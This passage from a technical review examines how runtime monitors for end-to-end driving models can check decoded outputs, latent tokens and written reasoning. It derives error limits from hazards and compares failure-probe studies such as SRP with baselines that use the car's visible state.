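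| Written reasoning | Yes, by anyone | Yes, against the scene and the trajectory | Differs between models | Doubtful |

Decoded objects, lanes and occupied cells are the easiest signals to check, because a radar can measure the distance implied by a bounding box. But they may not be relevant to the plan, since the planner may work from the tokens or the BEV grid instead. They also take computing time, because in a model such as PARA-Drive the modules that produce them would have to keep running while the car drives.

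Tokens are closer to what the planner receives. A monitor can check whether each vehicle has a token and whether the token's decoded position makes sense. It can't check the rest of the vector in the same way, because nobody knows what the correct values would be. The same is true of every value in raw latent features, so engineers usually compare these features with those from training drives and raise an alarm when they look unusual. But an unusual scene may be harmless, and a model can misjudge an ordinary merge, so engineers have to measure whether such alarms predict failures.

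### Written reasoning

A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces text as well as a trajectory. Before planning, it may output "slow down for the van merging from the right". An STPA analyst could use this text as the process model only if it describes the scene correctly and the trajectory follows from it.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested whether a monitor could compare a model's text with its trajectory. They collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, an open VLA model from NVIDIA, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first judged each text without looking at the trajectory. Fifty of the texts were unreliable, and 43 of those contained a claim that the images didn't support, such as describing a vehicle in the next lane as the lead vehicle. The texts were mostly reliable for routine driving, with 40 of 52 reliable when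 the model was following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 were reliable for lane changes.

Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't match the text. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, though nine unsafe trajectories are too few for a precise estimate.

Their automatic monitor gives the text and the trajectory to a language model, which judges whether they match. Given the trajectory only as waypoints, Claude Opus 5.5, the best-known of the four judges, caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs. When it was also given the trajectory's position relative to the lane, it caught 21 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 matching pairs. The improvement came largely from curves. In one case, the driving model's text described a nudge to the left, but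 the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road bent right. Relative to the lane, the trajectory did move left.

These results come from favourable conditions, because Yu and colleagues removed the 50 unreliable texts by hand, which can't be done while driving. The removed pairs included 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories. A check on every plan would also have to finish within a tenth of a second, because Alpamayo 1.5 produces ten plans a second. The best judge ran on a remote service that did not provide response times for individual queries. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, and uses one to give its driving system "hints" about unusual situations.

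A matching text also doesn't prove that the model acted on it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text of four models and had each model plan again from the same images. They subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the text to isolate the effect of changing its meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

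| Model | Average change in trajectory when the stated decision is rewritten | When the cameras are blank |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | None beyond the paraphrase | 2.41 m |

AutoVLA's trajectory changed more when the text was missing (0.45 metres) than when the text contained a different decision. The trajectory evidently depended more on the presence of text than on its content.

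Manalu and colleagues then checked whether each model, with its text unedited, went to the side it had named. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121. AutoVLA's driving usually matches its text but changes little when the text is edited, perhaps because the images and the route instruction determine both the text and the driving. Alpamayo 1.5's driving changes more with such edits, but its stated direction predicted the side it went to no better than chance.

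The Alpamayo figures are probably too pessimistic, because the test classified each trajectory as left or right by its end point. In the example from Yu and colleagues, a trajectory on a curve can include a small nudge to the left and still end far to the right. But curves should partly cancel out over many scenes, and the median end points for "left" and "right" in Alpamayo 1.5 were only one centimetre apart.

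Other findings seem to conflict. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave two models contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration, and the trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had images or its recent motion. But Yu and colleagues cite VLADriveBench, a set of simulator tests in which reasoning affected Alpamayo 1.5's behavior but not ORION's. They also cite an experiment in which disturbing Alpamayo-R1's sensors changed the trajectory 5.3 times as much when the text changed too. This result is weak evidence that the trajectory depends on the text, because a severe disturbance could change both separately.

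Alpamayo 1.5 ranks fairly consistently above ORION in how much it responds to its own text. To strengthen the link between text and trajectory, several developers now reward agreement between the two during training. *Commit2Drive* (2026) points out that such rewards encourage consistency but do not guarantee it. For now, the text is best treated as a second output to compare with the trajectory, not as a readout of the model's process model.

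### What companies say they can read

Waymo describes the fullest set of internal outputs, covering all four kinds of signal. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model whose components pass learned feature vectors to one another and which can be trained end to end. The model also produces compact structured outputs, including objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also shows written rationales from a vision-language model and predictions about other road users.

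A monitor that checks only the object outputs may miss information that later components receive. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo explains that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving, so the model learns how to represent each object. The article suggests that this representation is probably a learned vector. If so, a decoded box contains only part of the vector's information.

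Waymo also uses its design to argue against competitors. Its head of onboard software told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, and a list of readable outputs doesn't establish which ones its planner uses.

NVIDIA has released Alpamayo 1.5's weights, so outside researchers can examine its latent features as well as its text and trajectories. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, has said that engineers can probe the company's driving network for reasoning traces and a 3D representation of the scene. Outputs that engineers extract in the laboratory are useful for diagnosis, but a runtime monitor can use them only if the car computes them while driving.

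### From a hazard to a limit on error

A monitor also needs a threshold, which engineers can derive by working backwards from the hazard to the largest error the car can tolerate.

In a gentler version of the merge, the car closes on the van at 5 m/s. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the command, and the car then slows at 4 m/s² relative to the van. The gap shrinks by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres during the delay and by 5² / (2 × 4) = 3.1 metres during braking. The command must therefore come while the gap is at least 5.6 metres, or the vehicles will touch.

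Suppose the planner is a written rule that brakes when the perceived gap falls to 12 metres. If perception overestimates the gap by *e*, the rule acts when the true gap is 12 − *e*. The car is safe as long as

12 − *e* ≥ 5.6, or *e* ≤ 6.4 metres.

A team that wants two metres to spare would set the limit at 4.4 metres. The same reasoning gives a limit on missed detections. If perception loses the van when the gap is 12 metres, the car has 6.4 / 5, or about 1.3 seconds, before it must command braking. At ten frames a second, it can miss the van in 12 frames in a row.

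These limits hold only in the situation the engineers calculated them for. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the delay uses 4 metres and braking uses 8, so the rule needs the full 12 metres and leaves no room for error. A single accuracy requirement for all traffic would be either too loose for this case or needlessly strict for the slower one.

MoSAFE, a 2024 method, applies this backward reasoning to a chain of components. The analyst starts with a hazardous behaviour of the car, such as interrupted braking, and calculates how much of it leads to a crash. The analyst then works out which errors at the planner's input would cause that behaviour, and which errors at the input of the tracker, the component that follows objects from frame to frame, would cause those planner input errors. Each step looks for the *weakest precondition*, the complete set of input errors that would produce the unwanted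 output. If the exact set is too hard to work out, the analyst uses a larger one that is sure to contain it.

In the method's main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It can't hit the vehicle unless interruptions to its braking add up to about two seconds. At ten frames a second, that would require the detector to miss the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames of the approach. The calculation conservatively excludes the tracker's ability to bridge some missed frames from memory. The result is a limit on sequences of errors, which is more useful than an average error rate because missed frames tend to come in runs.

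MoSAFE checked such a calculation on a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. Its model predicted that the car could fail to detect the stopped vehicle for 16 consecutive frames and still be safe, including nine frames that the tracker would fill in from memory. In simulation, the car never collided in 100 runs with 23 missed frames, but it collided in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The prediction was conservative mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it lost sight of the vehicle.

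### Why the limit fails for a learned planner

In both calculations, the planner is a rule with a known response to any perceived gap. MoSAFE relies on that known response to work backward from the car's behaviour to the planner's input. It doesn't work backward through the neural network that detects objects, whose errors engineers estimate by testing. In an end-to-end model the planner is also a neural network, so the backward reasoning cannot reach the planner's input.

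In a rule-based car, *e* ≤ 6.4 metres is enough to prevent the crash, but with a learned planner it is neither sufficient nor necessary. Suppose the decoder correctly reports the gap to the van as 12 metres. A monitor that compares the decoded gap with a radar measurement raises no alarm, but a learned planner contains no instruction to brake at 12 metres. If it holds its speed, perhaps because its speed reading dominates the plan, the car hits the van 2.4 seconds later. In another case, the decoded gap may be 8 metres too long, which is over the limit, while the planner brakes in time because it read the van's position from the BEV grid.

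An experiment in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* shows such a gap between perception and planning in InterFuser, a research driving agent. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote a contract for each part of the agent, stating what the part may assume about its inputs and what it must then guarantee. Perception had to place other cars within 2 metres of their true position along the road and report every car ahead as being ahead. Control had to brake whenever the nearest detected car was within the stopping distance plus 1 metre. The researchers divided control into a planner, which calculates how far ahead the road is safe, and a decision part, which brakes if that distance is too short.

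They ran 288 simulated highway drives with two other cars that could cut in, and 62 ended in a crash. For each crash, they checked which contracts the agent had broken during the dangerous moments just before it.

| Part | Drives with a violation | Crashes with a violation just before |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |
| Planner, within control | 123 | 50 |
| Decision, within control | 105 | 45 |

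Before 50 of the 62 crashes, the planner at some point treated the road as clear even though the agent's own detections showed a car dangerously close. Goyal and colleagues found that this happened mainly when another car was only partly in the lane and the agent had misestimated its sideways position or angle. For example, a merging van is only partly in the lane for a second or so, and the planner can treat it as out of the way even if the agent has estimated its distance along the road correctly.

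Perception also broke its contract before nearly all the crashes, so the experiment doesn't rule out that better perception would have helped. The control contract is also strict. It calculates the stopping distance as if the car ahead were standing still, so it classes some normal following distances as dangerous. This is probably one reason at least half of the 127 drives with a control violation ended without a crash. A monitor that stopped the car at every violation would stop it too often to be practical.

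As well as checking whether the decoded gap is right, a monitor can apply the control contract's 12-metre rule: when the decoded gap is 12 metres or less and the car is closing at 5 m/s, the plan must brake. This check compares the gap with the waypoints, so it works whether or not the planner uses the gap. The 6.4-metre limit then applies again, but to the gap that the monitor reads. The monitor and the planner may still both be wrong for the same reason. If perception never formed a token for the van, the monitor has no gap to apply the rule to.

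### What to compare with on the road

Goyal and colleagues could check perception against the true position of every car, which the simulator provided. A monitor in a car on the road has no such reference, so it has to check the car's own signals against each other for contradictions.

Another sensor is usually the best reference. If the radar measures distance to within 1 metre, an alarm that triggers when the radar reading and the decoded gap differ by 5.4 metres or more will catch every overestimate above 6.4 metres. The radar reading has to reach the monitor directly, because the two values are no longer independent if it first passes through the same network as the camera images.

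Comparing the modules' outputs is cheaper because it needs no extra sensor. The predicted path might keep the van on the ramp while the occupancy output already places it in the car's lane, so one of them must be wrong. But both outputs come from the same BEV features, so if the van is missing from those features, it will be missing from both outputs and the comparison won't reveal the error.

The model's estimates must fit the laws of motion from one frame to the next. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap should shrink by half a metre every tenth of a second, so a jump of 6 metres is an error, as is a van that vanishes in the middle of the road. This check can detect sudden errors but not constant ones, because a gap estimate that is always 8 metres too long still shrinks at the right rate. A monitor can also compare an earlier forecast with what the van has since done, although by then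 there is less time left to brake.

STPA can help engineers choose among these checks. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) use STPA's causal scenarios to decide what to monitor, where in the system, and in what context. They tested monitors at several levels by injecting hazards into a model of an emergency braking system. For the merging van, this approach might give the following monitors.

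| Causal scenario | Signal to monitor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image has frozen | Camera input | The image should change as the car moves |
| Perception forms no token for the van | Agent tokens | A radar echo in the lane should have a matching token |
| The decoded gap is too long | Decoded box | Radar distance, with an alarm at a difference of 5.4 m |
| The forecast keeps the van on the ramp | Predicted paths | The van's position a few frames later |
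| The planner holds its speed although the gap is right | Waypoints | The 12-metre braking rule |

With these monitors in place, the log of a near miss can help distinguish two causes that look the same from outside the model. If the decoded gap matched the radar and only the waypoint monitor raised an alarm, the fault is probably in the planner's learned rule or in another of its inputs. If the radar showed a vehicle that had no token, the process model is the first place to look, provided a replacement test has shown that the planner relies on such tokens.

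## How well do internal representations predict driving failures?

Engineers can't check most latent features against a sensor, so they have to use past drives to work out which features should trigger a warning. They can use a novelty score, which flags unusual features, or train a probe to recognise features that came before failures. Both can predict failures, and probes are usually better at it. It is less clear whether internal features predict failures better than the car's speed and planned path do, and two 2026 papers point to different answers.

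Both papers measure monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

### Novelty scores

To build a novelty score, engineers run the frozen model over its training drives, collect a feature vector *h* for each frame, and fit a density model, which estimates how common each combination of features is. A frequent choice is a Gaussian mixture,

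*p*(*h*) = π₁*N*₁(*h*) + π₂*N*₂(*h*) + … ,

where each *N* is a bell-shaped cluster and each π is that cluster's share of the data. The novelty score is −log *p*(*h*). With one cluster and one feature that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 1 raises the score 0.5 above its minimum, and a value of 4 raises it by 8. The calculation needs no recorded failures, which is convenient because failures are rare. For the same reason, the score is not a probability of failure.

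Advani and colleagues tested novelty scores on VAD, using nuScenes recordings, and on LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from camera images but doesn't plan. They counted a VAD frame as a failure if the plan was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or if it hit a road user that the human's path avoided. Novelty predicted these failures about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.500 for image features and 0.526 for BEV features. For LaneSegNet, a failure meant that the predicted lanes were on average more than half a metre from the matching real ones. Novelty predicted these failures better, with an AUROC of 0.679 for image features and 0.729 for BEV features.

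Part of this difference may come from how Advani and colleagues condensed the features. For VAD, they averaged each BEV feature over the whole grid. A van covering 10 of 10,000 cells would contribute only a thousandth of that average. For LaneSegNet, they averaged each quarter of the grid separately. The two kinds of failure also differ. An unusual road layout is also hard to draw, but VAD's plan can count as a failure because a human driver sped up on an ordinary street, even when nothing in the images is unusual.

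Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *REDOUBT*, use a more flexible density model. Their method is for planners that receive lists of road users and map elements instead of camera images. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns to move points gradually from a simple, known distribution to the region where the training features lie. To score a new scene, the method traces its features *z*₁ back to their starting point *z*₀ and computes

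log *p*(*z*₁) = log *p*₀(*z*₀) − ∫ div *u* d*t*,

where *p*₀ is the simple distribution and *u* is the learned velocity. The last term corrects for how much the movement spreads neighbouring points apart.

A second network in REDOUBT estimates how far the plan will stray from human driving and whether it will cause a collision or leave the road. Because recorded violations are scarce, Wang and colleagues make training labels from geometry, with a penalty that grows as the planned path gets closer to an obstacle. They treat a plan as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain. An unfamiliar snow-covered ramp would therefore raise an alarm even if the planner were confident, as would an ordinary merge if the planner were uncertain. But if the planner is confidently wrong about an ordinary merge, the alarm is raised only if the second network predicts the collision. Wang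 and colleagues report that both parts outperform earlier methods in open-loop and closed-loop tests on the nuPlan planning benchmark.

### Probes trained on failures

A supervised failure probe learns from frames that engineers have labelled as failures or non-failures. For LaneSegNet, Advani and colleagues found that training on such labels raised the AUROC of the BEV features from 0.729 to 0.773 and that of the image features from 0.679 to 0.753. A probe using both sets of features reached 0.780. They also cite Wiederer and colleagues (2023), who found a similar pattern in trajectory prediction. In that study, a density model was good at detecting new kinds of scene, but a supervised model was better at predicting errors.

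For VAD, they trained the probe on 512 numbers from the planner that describe how the car relates to other road users and the map. It reached 0.844 for the failures described above, and 0.868 when they counted only distance from the human's path. Both scores are far above the novelty scores for VAD. Training on failures could explain the gap, but so could the probe's different features.

RiskMonitor predicts the collision loss, the training penalty for plans that come too close to other road users. Advani and colleagues call it the closest precedent for their VAD experiments. RiskMonitor reads planning tokens and road users' motion tokens from VAD and UniAD. The training program already calculates the penalty, so RiskMonitor can learn from ordinary recordings and does not need a crash for each failure label. However, the penalty scores the planned path and does not measure whether the car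 would have crashed.

The most useful internal signal also depends on the model and the fault. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, examines UniAD and another end-to-end model, ST-P3, when cameras fail. UniAD stops detecting anything, while ST-P3 produces noisy false detections. A monitor that warned of too few detections would catch the fault in UniAD but miss it in ST-P3. In the thesis, the outputs of the early auxiliary tasks gave the most information about the degradation.

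### The Structured Representation Probe

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe a very small failure probe, called SRP. It reads three groups of tokens from a frozen driving model: actor tokens for other road users, ego tokens for the car's own motion and plan, and map tokens for lanes and other road features. For each group it learns a risk direction *w* and an offset *b*, and gives every token *x* in the group a score,

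ℓ = *w* · *x* + *b*.

A token scores high if its numbers resemble those that tended to come before failures. All actor tokens share one direction, so the same formula applies to the merging van and to every other vehicle. Map tokens need their own direction, because the same position means different things in a lane's vector and a vehicle's vector.

SRP then has to combine the token scores into one. A plain average would hide a single dangerous vehicle among many harmless ones, so Liang and colleagues use log-mean-exp pooling,

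ρ = τ log [ (1/*N*) Σ exp(ℓₙ / τ) ],

where *N* is the number of tokens and τ, normally 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose the van's token scores 4 and nine other tokens score −2 each. The mean is −1.4. For log-mean-exp, e⁴ is 54.6 and nine times e⁻² is 1.2, so the sum is 55.8. A tenth of that is 5.58, and its logarithm is about 1.7. A logistic function converts the result into a warning between 0 and 1, which is 0.85 for the pooled score but would be only 0.20 for the mean.

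The pooled score always lies between the mean and the maximum. Because the formula divides by *N*, duplicating the whole list of tokens doesn't raise the score, but harmless tokens still dilute the warning somewhat. Adding ten more tokens at −2 lowers the score from 1.7 to about 1.05, so the same van affects the warning less in heavy traffic than on an empty road. SRP pools the tokens from all three groups together in this way to produce its final warning.

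To collect training data, Liang and colleagues ran each driving model on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark, and recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They labelled a frame positive if one of these failures happened within the next 2 seconds. The labels therefore mark closeness to a failure, not when the model's error began, so a frame 1.9 seconds before a crash is positive even if the model made its mistake a second later.

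During training, SRP also learns three auxiliary outputs for collisions with moving road users, collisions with fixed objects, and rule violations. Each output is a weighted sum of the pooled scores for the three groups, and its errors help adjust the shared risk directions. The alarm uses only the general warning. The probe has 800 to 2,300 trainable parameters and adds at most 2.7% to the driving model's running time.

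### Results on Bench2Drive

Liang and colleagues trained SRP on 132 routes, chose its settings on 44 more and tested it on the remaining 44. They compared it with three monitors that use the model's outputs. Temporal consistency measures how much recent plans and control commands change. Task-aware risk measures how alternative positions and paths for nearby road users would affect the plan. Task-relevant failure detection (TRFD) compares the cost of the plan under the predicted traffic and under alternatives.

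| Driving model | Monitor | AUROC | PR-AUC | Frame recall | Event recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.127 | 0.145 | 0.505 |
| | Task-aware risk | 0.570 | 0.088 | 0.060 | 0.431 |
| | TRFD | 0.496 | 0.080 | 0.046 | 0.320 |
| | SRP | 0.833 | 0.261 | 0.300 | 0.497 |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.167 | 0.175 | 0.573 |
| | Task-aware risk | 0.506 | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.339 |
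| | TRFD | 0.520 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.489 |
| | SRP | 0.868 | 0.339 | 0.439 | 0.725 |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.131 | 0.280 | 0.723 |
| | Task-aware risk | 0.677 | 0.055 | 0.109 | 0.739 |
| | TRFD | 0.639 | 0.060 | 0.145 | 0.667 |
| | SRP | 0.853 | 0.320 | 0.559 | 0.713 |

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also reflects how many alarms are false. A monitor that guesses at random gets a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive frames. Frame recall is the share of positive frames with an alarm, and event recall is the share of failures with at least one alarm in the 2 seconds before them. Both recall measures use a threshold that allows alarms in at most 5% of negative frames.

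SRP has the highest AUROC, PR-AUC and frame recall on all three models, but its frame-level warnings are still unreliable. TRFD is close to guessing on DriveTransformer, so its PR-AUC of 0.080 suggests that about 8% of frames are positive. At that rate, a frame recall of 30% with a 5% false-alarm rate means only about one alarm frame in three is correct.

SRP does less well on event recall. On DriveTransformer, temporal consistency caught 50.5% of failures and SRP caught 49.7%. On VAD, two other monitors did slightly better than SRP. These differences mean little, because the 44 test routes contain at most 44 events, and the gap on DriveTransformer is smaller than one event.

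Scattered alarms also raise event recall, because one alarm frame before a crash counts as a detection. A monitor that fired at random in 5% of steps would have at least one alarm in 87% of 40-step windows. Real alarms come in runs, which lowers this figure, but even TRFD caught 32% of DriveTransformer's failures, although it ranked frames no better than chance. This probably explains how temporal consistency can match SRP's event recall with half its frame recall. Whether SRP's warnings come early enough to be useful depends on what the car does with them.

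Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test routes, which is fair to all four monitors but not possible for a car on the road. They therefore also tested SRP on new routes with thresholds fixed in advance. On 220 Bench2Drive routes, it raised false alarms in 2.7% to 6.4% of negative frames and caught 69% to 72% of failures, depending on the driving model. On 20 CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 routes, it caught 50% to 68% of failures with a similar rate of false alarms. AUROC was 0.807 to 0.923 on the Bench2Drive routes and 0.769 to 0.878 on the Leaderboard routes.

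The transfer results are good evidence that SRP did not just memorise its training routes. But both sets of routes run in CARLA, the same simulator as the original routes, and each driving model had its own probe, so the results don't show that a probe would work on real roads or after the model's next round of training.

### Which tokens the warning comes from

To see where SRP gets its information, Liang and colleagues retrained it on DriveTransformer with some of the tokens or the auxiliary outputs removed.

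| Version of SRP | AUROC | PR-AUC | Event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.833 | 0.261 | 0.497 |
| Actor tokens only | 0.812 | 0.239 | 0.394 |
| Ego tokens only | 0.795 | 0.245 | 0.495 |
| Map tokens only | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.372 |
| Actor and map tokens | 0.784 | 0.229 | 0.310 |
| All tokens, no auxiliary outputs | 0.793 | 0.224 | 0.424 |

A probe that uses any one group of tokens beats temporal consistency's AUROC of 0.715. With only the ego tokens, the probe catches as many failures as the full probe does, and event recall drops most when the ego tokens are left out. Liang and colleagues also deleted tokens from a trained probe without retraining it, and tested it on the new Bench2Drive routes. AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.716 without the ego tokens, to 0.785 without the actor tokens and to 0.804 without the map tokens.

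Removing the auxiliary outputs lowers AUROC by 0.04, so they matter about as much as the choice of tokens. The pooling method matters less than the worked example might suggest, since replacing log-mean-exp with a plain mean lowers PR-AUC only from 0.261 to 0.251.

The importance of the ego tokens doesn't show that SRP needs internal access, because these tokens describe the car's motion and plan, and a monitor can get much of that information from the speed reading and the waypoints. The good result for actor tokens doesn't show it either. In DriveTransformer, tokens for road users, the map and the plan exchange information throughout the network, so an actor token may also contain part of the plan.

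Scoring each group separately helps engineers somewhat with diagnosis. Actor and ego scores rose before collisions, while the map score rose markedly before rule violations. But Liang and colleagues caution that these are only associations. In the highway merge, engineers could not tell from a high actor score whether perception had misplaced the van or the planner had ignored it.

### Testing for incremental value

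Advani and colleagues tested a probe's incremental value, meaning what it adds to a monitor that already has the model's visible state and outputs. For VAD, they trained a baseline monitor on the same failure labels as the latent probe. Its input was 24 numbers: nine for ego status, three for the route command and twelve for the coordinates of the six planned waypoints. They then trained the same kind of network on those 24 numbers plus the 512 planning features, and compared the two on identical frames.

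This comparison matters because two monitors' separate scores don't show whether they catch the same failures. Two monitors with equal AUROCs might each catch failures that the other misses, and combining them would then help.

LaneSegNet doesn't plan, so the baseline monitor received measurements of its predicted lanes, such as length, curvature and confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each definition of failure.

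| Failure | Latent features | Visible state and outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD: plan on average over 2 m from the human's path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: plan over 1 m to one side after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: final heading wrong by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: plan touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD: plan passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |
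| LaneSegNet: lanes over 0.5 m off | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |

The latent features predict most of these failures well, but the baseline matches or beats them in nearly every row, and combining the two gives no clear gain over the baseline alone. VAD had a distance or collision failure in 31.4% of frames. When a monitor rejected the fifth of frames it rated riskiest, the failure rate among the rest fell to 20.0% with latent features, 17.1% with the baseline and 17.6% with both.

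Advani and colleagues recalculated the differences on many random resamples of the test recordings to check whether small ones were due to chance. For LaneSegNet, adding the latent features changed AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.008. Over five training runs, the average change was 0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. Combining the two monitors' final scores instead of their inputs gave a gain of 0.007, with an interval that also included zero. These results are consistent with a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely for these features and this size of probe.

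Whether internal access appears valuable can depend on the baseline. When Advani and colleagues predicted the combined VAD failure, a probe on the latent features reached an AUROC of 0.844. That was higher than the baselines using ego status and the command (0.753) or the planned path and the command (0.815), but lower than the baseline using all three inputs (0.900).

A few of these results reflect the probe more than the features. Adding inputs can't remove information, so the drop from 0.924 to 0.917 means the network learned less well from 536 numbers than from 24. VAD also decodes its waypoints largely from these planning features, so the features should already contain most of the information in the waypoints. A larger probe, or one trained on more data, might extract it. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried every kind of monitor, but the practical problem remains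 because the waypoints supply this information without a probe.

### Failures that the baseline can't calculate

The first three VAD failures in the table partly favour the baseline, because they are defined by comparing the plan with the human driver's path, and the baseline has the plan as an input. Advani and colleagues therefore added two failures that depend on information the baseline did not receive. They used the nuScenes map to decide whether a plan touched the road boundary, and the recorded future positions of vehicles and pedestrians to decide whether it passed within a metre of a road user.

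Boundary contact is the stronger test. Even without a map, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.780 for the latent features and 0.802 for the two combined. For passing too close to road users, the latent features and the baseline were almost equal at about 0.70, and a more elaborate probe that used VAD's 32 most confident agent tokens did no better. Advani and colleagues do not report an AUROC for the combination here, so the two monitors might still catch different near misses. The missing result matters because this is the failure most like the merging van case.

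A monitor without a map can probably predict boundary contact because some manoeuvres are riskier than others. A car is more likely to touch a kerb in a sharp turn than when driving straight, and the planned waypoints distinguish the two. This effect can be strong. For heading errors, which are rare on straight roads and common in turns, the route command alone reached 0.795. Among strongly curved paths, where most heading errors occur, every monitor performed close to chance.

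A high AUROC across all driving may therefore mainly show that a monitor can distinguish turns from straight driving. Part of SRP's score might likewise come from recognising junctions where crashes are common. Liang and colleagues break down their results by type of failure but not by manoeuvre, so they don't rule this out.

### Why the two papers point in different directions

Liang and colleagues conclude that internal representations are useful for early warnings, but Advani and colleagues conclude that predicting failures is not a good enough reason to read them. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

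| | Liang and colleagues | Advani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driving data | Closed-loop simulation | Open-loop recordings |
| Failures | Crashes, rule violations and route departures within 2 seconds | Mostly differences between the plan and the human's path |
| Monitors without latent features | Plan changes and calculated traffic risk | Small networks given visible state and outputs |
| Trained on failures | Only SRP, as far as the paper describes | Both kinds of monitor |
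| Latent features added to the baseline | No | Yes |

The main weakness of the comparison by Liang and colleagues is that SRP was trained on failures from 132 routes, while temporal consistency follows a formula that assumes unstable plans are dangerous. SRP's lead of 0.118 in AUROC on DriveTransformer could therefore come from the tokens, from training on failures, or from both. Temporal consistency is also the kind of partial baseline against which VAD's latent features looked valuable in the audit by Advani and colleagues.

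The main weakness of the opposing evidence is that it comes from open-loop data. After three seconds, 79% of VAD's plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver's position, and 31.5% were more than a metre to one side. An average distance above 2 metres therefore often means only that the car would have driven faster or slower than the human. Speed and waypoints predict that kind of disagreement well, especially on nuScenes, where ego status largely determines many plans. A crash in closed loop depends more on what other road users do, and the actor tokens might contain information about them that the waypoints lack.

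Only Advani and colleagues tested incremental value directly, so their conclusion has better support for now. It does not extend to closed-loop crashes, which they did not study.

### An experiment that could decide

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing four monitors with the same training procedure and auxiliary outputs, using the drives, failure labels and route split of Liang and colleagues.

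| Monitor | Inputs |
|---|---|
| A | Ego status, route command, current waypoints and the last few plans |
| B | Everything in A, and SRP's tokens |
| C | Everything in A, and the decoded boxes, lanes and forecast paths |
| D | Everything in C, and SRP's tokens |

If B does no better than A, SRP's advantage came from training on failures, and a monitor does not need internal access. If B beats A but D does not beat C, the useful information is in the decoded outputs, which engineers can also check against radar. If D beats C, the tokens contain warning signs that the model's decoders leave out. That result would be the best argument for reading latent features.

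The team should resample whole routes when comparing the monitors, because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as separate evidence. The 220 new Bench2Drive routes would make a better test set than the original 44. Separate results for merges, turns and straight driving would show whether a monitor does more than recognise the manoeuvre.

The comparison could also include other monitors that don't use latent features. *FuzzRisk* (2025), for example, estimates collision risk from disagreements between the objects the car's 3D detector finds and those found separately in a depth map. If the detector misses a van but the depth map shows something in its place, the monitor can raise an alarm even when the driving model's plan is smooth and has high confidence.

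*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a different baseline, the model's raw inputs. It studies driving policies that receive lists of vehicles and map elements and were trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. One probe predicted another vehicle's position one to four seconds ahead from a policy's internal features, and a second did so from its raw inputs. The internal features gave better predictions, but mostly for simple behaviour such as driving straight. The gains were much smaller for turns.

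Jeon and colleagues found that in near-collisions, the policies often formed a prediction of the critical vehicle too late. A probe cannot read the forecast of the van's merge before the model has formed it. An internal monitor may therefore have the least information when a warning is most needed, although a failure probe might still detect other signs of trouble.

Jeon and colleagues also replaced a wrong forecast of a nearby vehicle in the policy's features with the correct one, and the policy's plan moved toward a safer path. These forecasts therefore affect planning and are worth monitoring. However, they read the corrected plans from the features with another probe, so this experiment doesn't show that the cars would have avoided the collisions.

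## What is gained and lost by building modular constraints into the model?

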